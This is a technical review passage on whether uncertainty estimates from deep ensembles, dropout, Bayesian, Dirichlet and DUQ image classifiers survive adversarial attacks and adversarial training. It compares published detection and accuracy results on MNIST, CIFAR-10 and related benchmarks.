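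The attack on ensembles took 150 steps of 0.002, enough to move a pixel by 0.3 without the budget limit. This is thirty times the distance available to the attack on DUQ, so the experiment cannot show whether ensembles are less robust than DUQ at 8/255. The scores on familiar images aren't comparable either, because the ensemble score is a variance and the DUQ score is a distance in feature space.

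The choice of objective may also have weakened the DUQ attack. If the software maximised the kernel value instead of minimising the squared distance, the attack may have had almost no gradient on images far from every centroid.

The damage at small budgets is still real, since a stronger attack could only make DUQ's score worse. The experiment has a clear advantage over Zeng's because it used DUQ's distance score directly, without turning it into probabilities. Repeating it with 150 steps of 0.002, and trying each of the ten centroids in turn, would show how much of DUQ's remaining accuracy was due to the short attack.

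## Tests of uncertainty as a detector of adversarial inputs

If a model's uncertainty score rises on altered inputs, a system can use the score to detect them and withhold any answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. An attacker who wants a wrong answer may then also have to keep the score below that threshold. These attacks try to change the predicted class, unlike attacks on confidence alone, which leave it unchanged.

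Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and classified attackers by what they know about the detector. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and tries to fool only the classifier, while an aware attacker knows the detector in full and tries to fool both. Several detectors failed even the easier test of catching an unaware attacker's images.

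Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial and the detector catches all 10, it also flags about 100 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct.

### The dropout detector and its evasion

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout switched on and used the variance of the predictions as an uncertainty score. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, then checked how often the attack raised the variance. Their attacks included JSMA, which makes large changes to a few pixels, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong class.

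| Attack | MNIST, variance rose (%) | CIFAR-10, variance rose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2 | 74.7 |
| Iterative, stopping at the first wrong answer | 99.2 | 83.4 |
| Iterative, continuing well past it | 60.7 | 4.0 |
| JSMA | 98.7 | 93.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5 | 92.9 |

The two iterative rows differ only in when the attack stops. As with Ledda's auto-target attack, uncertainty rises while the predicted class is changing and falls once the dropout versions of the network agree on the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the longer attack raised the variance on only 4% of images, even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

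The headline results don't show this weakness because they combine the variance with a second score, the density of training images around the altered image in feature space. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. For the longer iterative attack on CIFAR-10 it reached 0.954, presumably because of the density score, which fell on 98.8% of those images. Feinman and colleagues also used examples of the same attacks they tested to train the rule that combines the two scores.

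Carlini and Wagner re-tested the variance score alone, with 30 dropout runs per image. On MNIST, it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA images, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It detected 75% of images made with their own, stronger attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, for which they give no false-alarm rate. In all of these tests, the attacker did not know about the detector.

Their first aware attack combined the variance and the classifier's scores in one function, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. An evaluator who stopped there might have called it robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the variance, which comes from probabilities and is on a very different scale from the raw scores, so no single weight $c$ suited the whole attack. They removed the variance from the objective, sampled $K$ dropout versions of the network, and tried to make every one of them predict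 the target class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z_j(x')_i$ is version $j$'s raw score for class $i$, and $\kappa$ sets how far the score of the target class $t$ must exceed the others. If every version confidently predicts $t$, the variance is low even though the attack never computes it. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

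Evading the detector took larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the average Euclidean distance rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people can see the change. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, and the change was still invisible. That distance is below 1.74, the maximum when every pixel can change by up to 8/255. Carlini and Wagner called dropout "the only defense we evaluate that is not completely broken".

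The successful objective is also a natural way to attack a deep ensemble, with its members replacing the dropout versions. The fivefold increase may not carry over, because a deep ensemble has no unseen random versions to fool. Carlini and Wagner compare fooling those versions to making an adversarial image that also fools another model, which took about four times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10. But separately trained members may differ more than dropout versions of one network do, which would make them harder to fool together.

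### Errors behind a favourable result

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. The entropy of the averaged prediction is high for any ambiguous image, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and would set off false alarms. They preferred mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the $T$ individual predictions:

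$$\mathcal{I} = \mathcal{H}(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{H}(p_t).$$

If every version of the network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is at its maximum but the mutual information is zero. If half the versions are certain of "cat" and the other half are certain of "dog", both are high. Smith and Gal also showed that the variance used by Feinman and colleagues is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information.

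Because mutual information can never exceed the entropy, an attack that makes the averaged prediction confidently wrong pushes both towards zero.

The tests of mutual information and entropy used photographs of cats and dogs and a ResNet with dropout near its output. The detector was supposed to flag attacked photographs, but not ordinary ones or ones with random noise. At the smaller of two attack budgets, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.73 against an iterative attack, 0.66 against a version with momentum and 0.56 against a one-step attack. The corresponding AUROCs for entropy were 0.07, 0.05 and 0.43, so the model nearly always looked more certain on images from the iterative attacks than on unattacked images.

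Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors in the code behind this test. The normalisation layers leaked statistics from the test batch, so an image's score could depend on the other images processed with it. The code cropped the noisy photographs incorrectly. It also applied the softmax function twice, which distorts the loss used to construct an attack. With two classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.73.

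As a result, the model accepted the noisy photographs and rejected both the clean and the attacked ones. This could produce a good score even without detecting attacks. Suppose half of the unattacked images are noisy, the model is more certain about all the noisy images than about any attacked one, and its uncertainty doesn't distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The AUROC is then $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.75$, close to the reported 0.73. After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues found that detection was no better than chance and that mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

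### Bayesian networks under longer attacks

Feng and colleagues found similar problems in tests of accuracy. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues had reported 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under PGD for Bayesian networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the accurate but slow method Gal and Smith used to test their idealised argument. With the errors corrected, accuracy was 2.2%. For variational inference, a faster approximation, the corrections lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 0.1%. The original attack had averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Very large raw scores had also made many gradients exactly zero, and this code too applied softmax twice.

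Zhang and colleagues (2021) computed each attack on one randomly chosen network instead of on the average. With a revised attack, the accuracy of their regularised network on MNIST fell from 11.4% to 4.2% at a budget of 0.16. The same mistake is easy to make with a deep ensemble, where it turns a white-box attack into a transfer attack.

In their own experiments, Feng and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD and sampled ten networks at each step. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods had accuracies of 4.2% to 5.3%, compared with 4.7% for an ordinary network.

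To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones in steps of 1%, and averaged the model's accuracy on the remaining images. If the model gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5, a random one scores 50, and one that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5. The last column of the table shows results for an aware attack, which uses 40 steps to change the model's answer and another 40 to lower its uncertainty.

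| Model and data | FGSM | PGD, unaware | PGD, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, MNIST | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Dropout, MNIST | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| Variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

Against PGD, most of the detectors rejected clean images before attacked ones, even when the attacker ignored the uncertainty. Feinman's longer attack had produced the same reversal seven years earlier. Because most of the detectors were already failing, the uncertainty-aware attack made them only slightly worse.

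The FGSM scores look much better, partly because FGSM often failed to change the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, the dropout network still classified 26% of the FGSM images correctly, so a random detector would have scored about 60 instead of 50.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the exception, with scores on MNIST that stayed above chance even under the aware attack at the large budget of 0.3. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it scored 47.7 and 41.3 under the two PGD attacks, slightly below chance but better than the other methods. More accurate Bayesian averaging may therefore help somewhat, but the network tested had only about 100,000 parameters.

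Feng and colleagues also attacked unfamiliar images, as Zeng and colleagues did. When they mixed CIFAR-10 images with SVHN house numbers, a dropout network scored 77.5 without an attack and 75.3 under an FGSM attack designed to lower its uncertainty on the house numbers. Forty steps of PGD reduced the score to 15.3. This adds to the doubts about the high rejection rates of Zeng's ensembles, which may have been tested against only a one-step attack.

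### Models that predict a Dirichlet distribution

Some single networks express uncertainty by predicting a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class. Dividing each $\alpha_c$ by their sum $\alpha_0$ gives the class probabilities, and $\alpha_0$ measures how much evidence the model has. With two classes, outputs of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give equal probabilities, but only (1, 1) indicates ignorance.

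*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four of these models. Only PostNet estimates density, using a normalising flow, a network that learns the distribution of features in the training data. PriorNet trains on both familiar and unfamiliar images. DDNet is a single network trained to reproduce the spread of predictions from an ensemble, here of five networks. EvNet uses a squared-error loss. None of the four is DUQ or classifies by distance to a class centre.

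Kopetzki and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, chance is about 50. If every attacked image looks more certain than every clean one, the precision at recall $r$ is $r/(1+r)$, and the area is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{r}{1+r}\,dr = 1-\ln 2 \approx 0.307.$$

A score near 31 is therefore the worst possible. Many scores in the paper's tables are exactly 30.7 or 30.8, which suggests that the numbers were indeed equal. These are the CIFAR-10 results at three Euclidean budgets, all against unaware attackers:

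| Model | PGD, 0.2 | PGD, 0.5 | PGD, 2.0 | FGSM, 0.2 | FGSM, 0.5 | FGSM, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 66.9 | 42.1 | 31.6 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| PriorNet | 56.0 | 55.6 | 42.2 | 63.1 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| DDNet | 60.5 | 57.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| EvNet | 46.9 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 65.7 |

All four models detect FGSM attacks moderately well at every budget. Under PGD, none does much better than chance at budgets of 0.5 and above, and at 2.0 PostNet and DDNet almost always assign lower uncertainty to attacked images than to clean ones.

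The choice of uncertainty measure can greatly change the result. At a budget of 4.0, PostNet scored 31.2 when Kopetzki and colleagues used the total evidence $\alpha_0$, but 80.7 when they used mutual information. The attack targeted neither measure, so the 80.7 shows only that mutual information could detect this particular attack. The paper also lists identical PGD figures for CIFAR-10 under total evidence and under differential entropy, another uncertainty measure, so one of the two sets is probably mislabelled.

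On MNIST, PriorNet scored 97.1 at a budget of 0.5, but it still classified 97.4% of the attacked images correctly, so it was mostly flagging changes that had not caused errors. It remained a useful detector at a budget of 4.0, where it scored 82.9 and classified only 4.8% of the images correctly.

On measurements of electric motor currents, PostNet's detection score was 99.0 at an attack budget of 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues attribute this score to its density estimates. But a budget of 0.1 was enough to reduce PostNet's accuracy on this data from 98.3% to 13.1%, and its detection score at that budget was 47.7. The study reports areas under curves for these attacks, not false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold.

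#### A more favourable result for prior networks

In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) reached a much more optimistic conclusion about PriorNet's predecessor. They trained one version on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and another that also learned to be uncertain about FGSM images. They compared these with an ordinary network and the same network with dropout.

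The joint success rate is the share of attacks that both change the model's answer and evade detection. The detector's threshold is set so that this rate equals the false-alarm rate, so a joint success rate of 15% also means that the detector rejects 15% of ordinary images.

Under unaware ten-step attacks, the joint success rate exceeded 90% for the ordinary network and for dropout, and reached 80% for the standard prior network. It peaked at 15% for the prior network trained on FGSM images. That is a large improvement, but few real systems could tolerate rejecting 15% of their ordinary inputs.

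The 15% peak occurred in a narrow range of budgets. The rates beyond it must be too low, for the same reason that the rejection rates of Zeng's ensembles were too high at larger budgets.

Malinin and Gales designed the aware attack to change the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. They swapped the $\alpha$ values of the most likely and second most likely classes, making the latter the target, and tried to make the network output the resulting Dirichlet distribution. They ran between 10 and 100 steps at a budget of 40, apparently on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The attack produced the target class almost every time on the ordinary network, but only 45% of the time on the standard prior network and 40% on the one trained on FGSM images. The AUROC of the prior networks fell by only about 10 points.

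A budget of 40 is five times the usual 8, so a success rate of 40% to 45% probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the model. The attack also had to match one particular distribution over all ten classes, which is stricter than necessary because an attacker would accept any wrong class with uncertainty below the threshold. The paper does not mention random restarts. Malinin and Gales call for tests with stronger attacks that try to evade detection.

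### Deep ensembles and DUQ as detectors

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, built 24 Android malware detectors from four network designs and six ways of handling uncertainty, including a deep ensemble and an ensemble with weighted votes. The attacker alters a malicious app so that the detector classifies it as harmless, without changing what the app does. Uncertainty helped with apps from new sources or later dates but did not expose adversarial apps, and Li and colleagues concluded that attacks can make these calibration efforts useless.

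*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an ensemble whose members are trained to classify ordinary images correctly and to disagree on inputs outside the training data. The ensemble flags any image on which its members show little agreement. It detected 68.1% of adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. It was also more sensitive to random noise than an undefended model, which could cause false alarms on grainy photographs. The 68.1% detection rate does not apply to a plain deep ensemble, whose members are trained separately and not trained to disagree.

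Smith and Gal suggested combining several dropout networks with different starting weights. On MNIST, even a small ensemble of this kind had fewer regions of false confidence far from the data. They showed this on a map of the model's uncertainty but did not measure how many attacks the ensemble would detect.

*Attacking Bayes* does not test a deep ensemble. But if an attacker unaware of the detector keeps raising an ensemble's loss until every member agrees on the wrong class, the attack would also remove the uncertainty that signals it, as happened with the Bayesian networks. An attack computed on one member is more likely to leave the others disagreeing, so testing with it would make the ensemble look like a better detector than it is.

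For DUQ, the closest evidence in these studies comes from Feinman's density score, which sums Gaussian kernels between an image's features and those of every training image in the predicted class. DUQ instead uses one kernel around a learned centroid and trains the network to suit it. Published results for the density score conflict. Feinman and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the density on 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner found that the altered image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the score was useless there.

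The size of the changes may explain the conflict. Feinman and colleagues used a version of the attack that alters as few pixels as possible, and its changes had an average Euclidean length of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the Euclidean length and needed changes of only about 0.2 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. The two groups also used different networks.

On MNIST the density score did detect attacks that ignored it, so Carlini and Wagner designed one that took it into account. Their attack first finds an ordinary adversarial image, then adjusts it until its density is higher than that of half the training images. This raised the average distance from the original image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the changes. The attack uses the negative logarithm of the density to avoid flat gradients, as minimising $50d^2$ would in an attack on DUQ.

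## Experiments that add adversarial training

Most models in the detection tests were trained only on ordinary images. When a model combines an uncertainty method with adversarial training, either one could explain a good result. In Grefenstette and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training provided nearly all the protection, and averaging separately trained networks added little.

### A network that learned the attack

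Manunza (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 for a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both training and testing. Each column corresponds to a different kind of training image.

| Test | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | Entropy-raising |
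|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | 84 | 82 | 88 |
| FGSM | 15 | 91 | 54 | 50 |
| PGD, 50 steps, ten restarts | 0 | 0 | 49 | 46 |
| Entropy-raising, 50 steps, ten restarts | 0 | 2 | 76 | 60 |

Dropout alone gave no protection against the long PGD attack. Adding PGD training raised the dropout network's accuracy to 49%, close to the 46% that Grefenstette and colleagues measured at the same budget for an adversarially trained network with no uncertainty method. The thesis doesn't include a PGD-trained network without dropout, so its results don't show whether dropout contributed to the 49%.

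The FGSM-trained network performs very well under FGSM but has no robustness under PGD. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so at each update the network trains on only one altered version of an image, at a corner of the permitted region. The network can reduce its training loss either by becoming less sensitive to small changes in general or by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless corner. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and finds the adversarial examples that remain.

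The network did better on FGSM images (91%) than on unaltered ones (84%), which is also suspicious. FGSM uses the true label to choose its pattern of changes, so the network may have learned to infer the label from that pattern.

Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it can happen suddenly. In a separate experiment, Manunza found that accuracy under ten-step PGD tracked accuracy under FGSM until about update 4,700, then fell almost to zero. With 45,000 training images in batches of 256, the drop came at roughly the 27th of 200 passes through the data, and the network was still moderately robust on the 20th.

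Every member of a deep ensemble trained with the original recipe's optional FGSM step could fail in this way, although the recipe's budget is only 2.55/255. The thesis tested budgets from 4/255 to 10/255, and the overfitting appeared as the budget grew. When FGSM started from a random point, the overfitting still appeared, but at a larger budget. The recipe also trains on the unaltered images, which may help. An ensemble built this way may well avoid the collapse, but it will have been trained only on changes less than a third the size of the usual 8/255. Raising the training budget for more protection would bring back the risk, and a test with FGSM would not reveal the problem.

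### Training on images that raise uncertainty

The last column of the table shows the thesis's own proposal. It replaces the loss in PGD with the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ of the model's averaged prediction $\bar p$:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{H}(\bar p(x+\delta^{(t)}))\big)\Big).$$

Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss after the image has crossed into a wrong class. With a large perturbation budget, it can change the image so much that the original label is no longer right, yet the network still trains on the altered image with that label. An attack that raises entropy instead is meant to avoid this. Entropy is highest near the boundary between classes and falls beyond it, so the attack should stop around the boundary.

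On CIFAR-10 it gave higher accuracy than PGD training on ordinary images (88% versus 82%) and slightly lower accuracy under PGD (46% versus 49%). The thesis gives confidence intervals of about six points either side of the two PGD figures, so the difference between them means little. Oddly, PGD training was also the better defence against the entropy-raising attack, with 76% accuracy versus 60%.

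One experiment in the thesis trained a five-member deep ensemble on MNIST, altering the networks' internal features instead of the pixels. Entropy-raising changes again left accuracy on ordinary images higher than PGD changes did, and the resulting models were more robust to attacks on the pixels. The experiment did not include a single network trained with entropy-raising changes, so it does not show what the ensemble added.

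Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, gave the method a new name and a small theorem. Put two classes on a line, with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and a boundary at $\omega_n$. Entropy-raising changes move each training point to a random place between itself and the boundary. The boundary then moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a random point between the two altered points. On average, its next position is

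$$\mathbb{E}[\omega_{n+1}] = \Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)\omega_n + \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},$$

so it drifts towards the midpoint whatever the budget. Loss-raising changes of more than half the distance between the centres would carry points past the midpoint with their old labels, and could turn the classifier the wrong way round. This explains the appeal of the method, but a deep network on images has no such simple boundary.

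Their main experiments tested single networks with AutoAttack. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, with and without data augmentation (training on randomly varied copies of the images).

| Training | No augmentation, ε = 0.01 | No augmentation, ε = 0.03 | Augmentation, no attack | Augmentation, ε = 0.01 | Augmentation, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.7 | 31.2 | 83.8 | 72.9 | 47.6 |
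| Entropy-raising | 64.2 | 33.4 | 87.5 | 76.9 | 37.1 |

Without augmentation, entropy-raising training was slightly ahead at both budgets. With augmentation, both methods improved at the smaller budget, but PGD training led by more than ten points at the larger budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, entropy-raising training was ahead at the smaller budget (79.3% to 75.7%) and behind at the larger one (39.7% to 43.3%). The method seems to trade some robustness to large changes for accuracy on ordinary and slightly altered images. These networks used neither dropout sampling nor an ensemble, so their "uncertainty" was only the entropy of one softmax output, and any gains came from the choice of training images.

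### DUE with and without spectral normalisation

The thesis also applied adversarial training to DUE. The feature extractor was a Wide ResNet trained for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Manunza tested the model with 50-step PGD and ten restarts, then repeated the experiment without spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. Manunza ran each setting three times and plotted the results as curves over the course of training.

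| Training images | With spectral normalisation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Slightly more robust than entropy-raising training | Higher peak, then a decline |
| Entropy-raising, 10 steps | Sharp, brief drops in accuracy | Stable and more robust than with it |
| FGSM | Robustness rises and falls, with sharp drops | Collapse around pass 15, no recovery |
| Entropy-raising, 1 step | Robustness rises and falls, with sharp drops | A later drop, then recovery |

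Without spectral normalisation, PGD training fell behind entropy-raising training around pass 60. Manunza suggests that the normalisation keeps the learned features well behaved, which stabilises PGD training but leaves entropy-raising training too little room to explore. The thesis cites earlier work showing that PGD training is equivalent to a penalty on how far a network can stretch its inputs near the data, so it plausibly interacts with spectral normalisation. The evidence for the details is weak because it comes from three runs with unstable curves.

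PGD training gave the highest robustness with spectral normalisation switched off, so the normalisation was not the source of the protection. How much DUE's Gaussian process contributed is unknown, because the CIFAR-10 experiments include neither a DUE model trained on ordinary images nor a PGD-trained Wide ResNet without the Gaussian process. If DUE masks its gradients, as its odd results in Zeng's comparison might suggest, testing it with PGD attacks would also overstate its robustness.

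The CIFAR-10 experiments measure accuracy, so the only evidence on whether DUE's uncertainty remains useful after adversarial training comes from a two-dimensional toy problem. Those results are a little worrying. PGD training left DUE uncertain almost everywhere, including where there was plenty of data. Entropy-raising training preserved a sensible boundary but made the model less uncertain in empty regions, probably because the attack had pushed training points into them. This matters because DUE's main purpose is to detect inputs from such regions. However, the toy problem may not be a good guide, because PGD training stopped DUE from learning the toy data properly, which did not happen on CIFAR-10.

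### Robust networks under attacks on their confidence

Ledda and colleagues asked whether adversarial training also protects a model's uncertainty. The journal version of *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* measures how far an attacker can push the entropy of a prediction in either direction. If $\delta^{\uparrow}$ is the change that raises the entropy most and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ the one that lowers it most, the uncertainty span of an image is

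$$\mathcal{H}\big(p(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - \mathcal{H}\big(p(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big).$$

A small span means the attacker has little control. A better attack could only widen the span, so the measured span is a lower bound.

The theoretical argument covers two classes and unlimited data. Let $z$ be the true probability that an image belongs to class A. Ordinary training is at its best when the model outputs exactly $z$. Now suppose an attacker can always lower the probability of the correct class by $\beta$. The model's expected loss when it outputs $a$ becomes

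$$-z\log(a-\beta) - (1-z)\log(1-a-\beta),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $a = z - \beta(2z-1)$. This lies closer to a half than $z$ does. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the best output is 0.74, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training should therefore make a model underconfident on ordinary images.

The argument from there to robustness is weaker. The derivation treats $\beta$ as fixed, although adversarial training is meant to reduce it. Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants low entropy must reduce it by more when it starts high. That is true for a fixed target, but a high starting value also allows a larger drop. For attacks that raise entropy, they argue that a robust model keeps more images away from the decision boundary, where two-class entropy is highest. But with ten classes, entropy can rise substantially without the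 image crossing any boundary.

The tests covered 23 adversarially trained networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet. All were single networks without dropout sampling, so the results do not cover ensembles. The attacks used 150 PGD steps, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last three columns of the table show accuracy minus average confidence, in percentage points, so a positive number means underconfidence.

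| Network | Robust accuracy (%) | Average span | No attack | Attack to raise confidence | Attack to lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.1 | 0.37 | 27 | 19 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (2022) | 52.5 | 0.34 | 39 | 29 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 63.9 | 0.92 | 15 | 4 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 0.82 | 9 | −6 | 22 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.5 | 1.35 | 16 | 2 | 24 |
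| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (2019) | 29.2 | 2.27 | 6 | −20 | 20 |

The largest possible entropy is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. On the best CIFAR-10 network in the table, the attacker controlled about a sixth of that range on average. The span is only loosely related to robust accuracy. For example, the 2022 ResNet-18 had one of the smallest spans but was among the least robust networks by accuracy. The smallest span, 0.15, came from a network whose gradients are known to mislead attacks, and Ledda and colleagues mark that result as unreliable.

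Most of the networks were underconfident before any attack, as the theory predicts, and only nine of the 23 became overconfident on average under the attack designed to make them so. Their apparent resistance comes partly from this initial underconfidence. One network was 92% accurate but only about 60% confident, and an attack that raises the confidence of such a network makes it better calibrated on average.

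A ranking test is harder to pass this way. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images with 800 from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, and attacked the unfamiliar ones to lower their entropy. For five of six networks, AUROC fell from about 0.82 to 0.84 without the attack to 0.64 to 0.68 with it, a serious loss but still better than chance. The sixth, the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so the attacked images usually looked more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. With MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images, the first five networks scored only 0.60 to 0.78 even without an attack. An attacker who also raised the entropy of the familiar images could lower all these AUROCs further.

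All 23 classifiers had adversarial training, so the leaderboard can't show how much the training helped. Ledda and colleagues directly compare adversarially trained and ordinary networks only in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The average span was 0.25 for an adversarially trained network and 2.64 for an ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. The two had different architectures, but the gap is so large that the training probably accounts for most of it. However, adversarial training does not always help. It did not help Galil and El-Yaniv's EfficientNet at a budget of 0.005.

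### Training an ensemble to defend its uncertainty

An ensemble can also train directly against attacks on its disagreement. Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, did this with five networks that each used dropout. They measured uncertainty by the mutual information $\mathcal{I}$. Their attack takes one FGSM-style step to lower it, with a budget $\epsilon$ drawn at random up to $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.02$, or about 5/255. For $K$ classes, training adds to the usual loss the penalty

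$$5\left(\frac{\mathcal{I}(x') - \mathcal{I}(x)}{\log K} - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

The penalty trains the ensemble to become more uncertain in proportion to the size of the change, even though the change was meant to make it less uncertain. For the largest allowed change, the target is an increase of $\log K$, the maximum possible, even though a person could hardly tell the altered image from the original. The ensemble therefore learns to give uncertain predictions for slightly altered images rather than to classify them correctly. The method also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

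Everett and colleagues tested how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar images at false-alarm rates below 1%. They measured the area under the curve, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.75 means that the ensemble detects about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over those rates. Each pair in the table gives the score without the attack on the unfamiliar images, then with it.

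| Familiar / unfamiliar | Dropout ensemble | Deep ensemble with FGSM training | Ensemble with uncertainty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / clothing | 0.62, 0.50 | 0.55, 0.52 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.75, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.75, 0.57 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.68, 0.84 |
| ImageNet subset / product photographs | 0.53, 0.50 | not tested | 0.58, 0.53 |

The middle column is close to the 2016 deep ensemble recipe with its optional FGSM step, although the members also used dropout during training. It barely beat chance on these pairs even without an attack, so the attack could not reduce its performance much further. It may have been hurt by two changes from the original recipe, which were training for only ten passes through the data and using mutual information as the score instead of the entropy or largest value of the averaged prediction. The same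 FGSM-trained networks did better with dropout left on, scoring 0.65 on the first pair and 0.67 on the third without an attack, but both scores fell to 0.50 under attack.

Uncertainty training looks far stronger, but the CIFAR-10 row gives reason for caution, because the ensemble detected more of the house numbers after the attack (0.84) than before it (0.68). An attacker could have left the images alone, so the true score under attack is at most 0.68. The attack was failing, and it was the same kind of one-step attack that the ensemble had trained on. Manunza's network, also trained on a one-step attack (FGSM), scored 91% against FGSM and nothing against PGD. Everett and colleagues point out that repeating their step would make a stronger attack, but they leave that test to future work.
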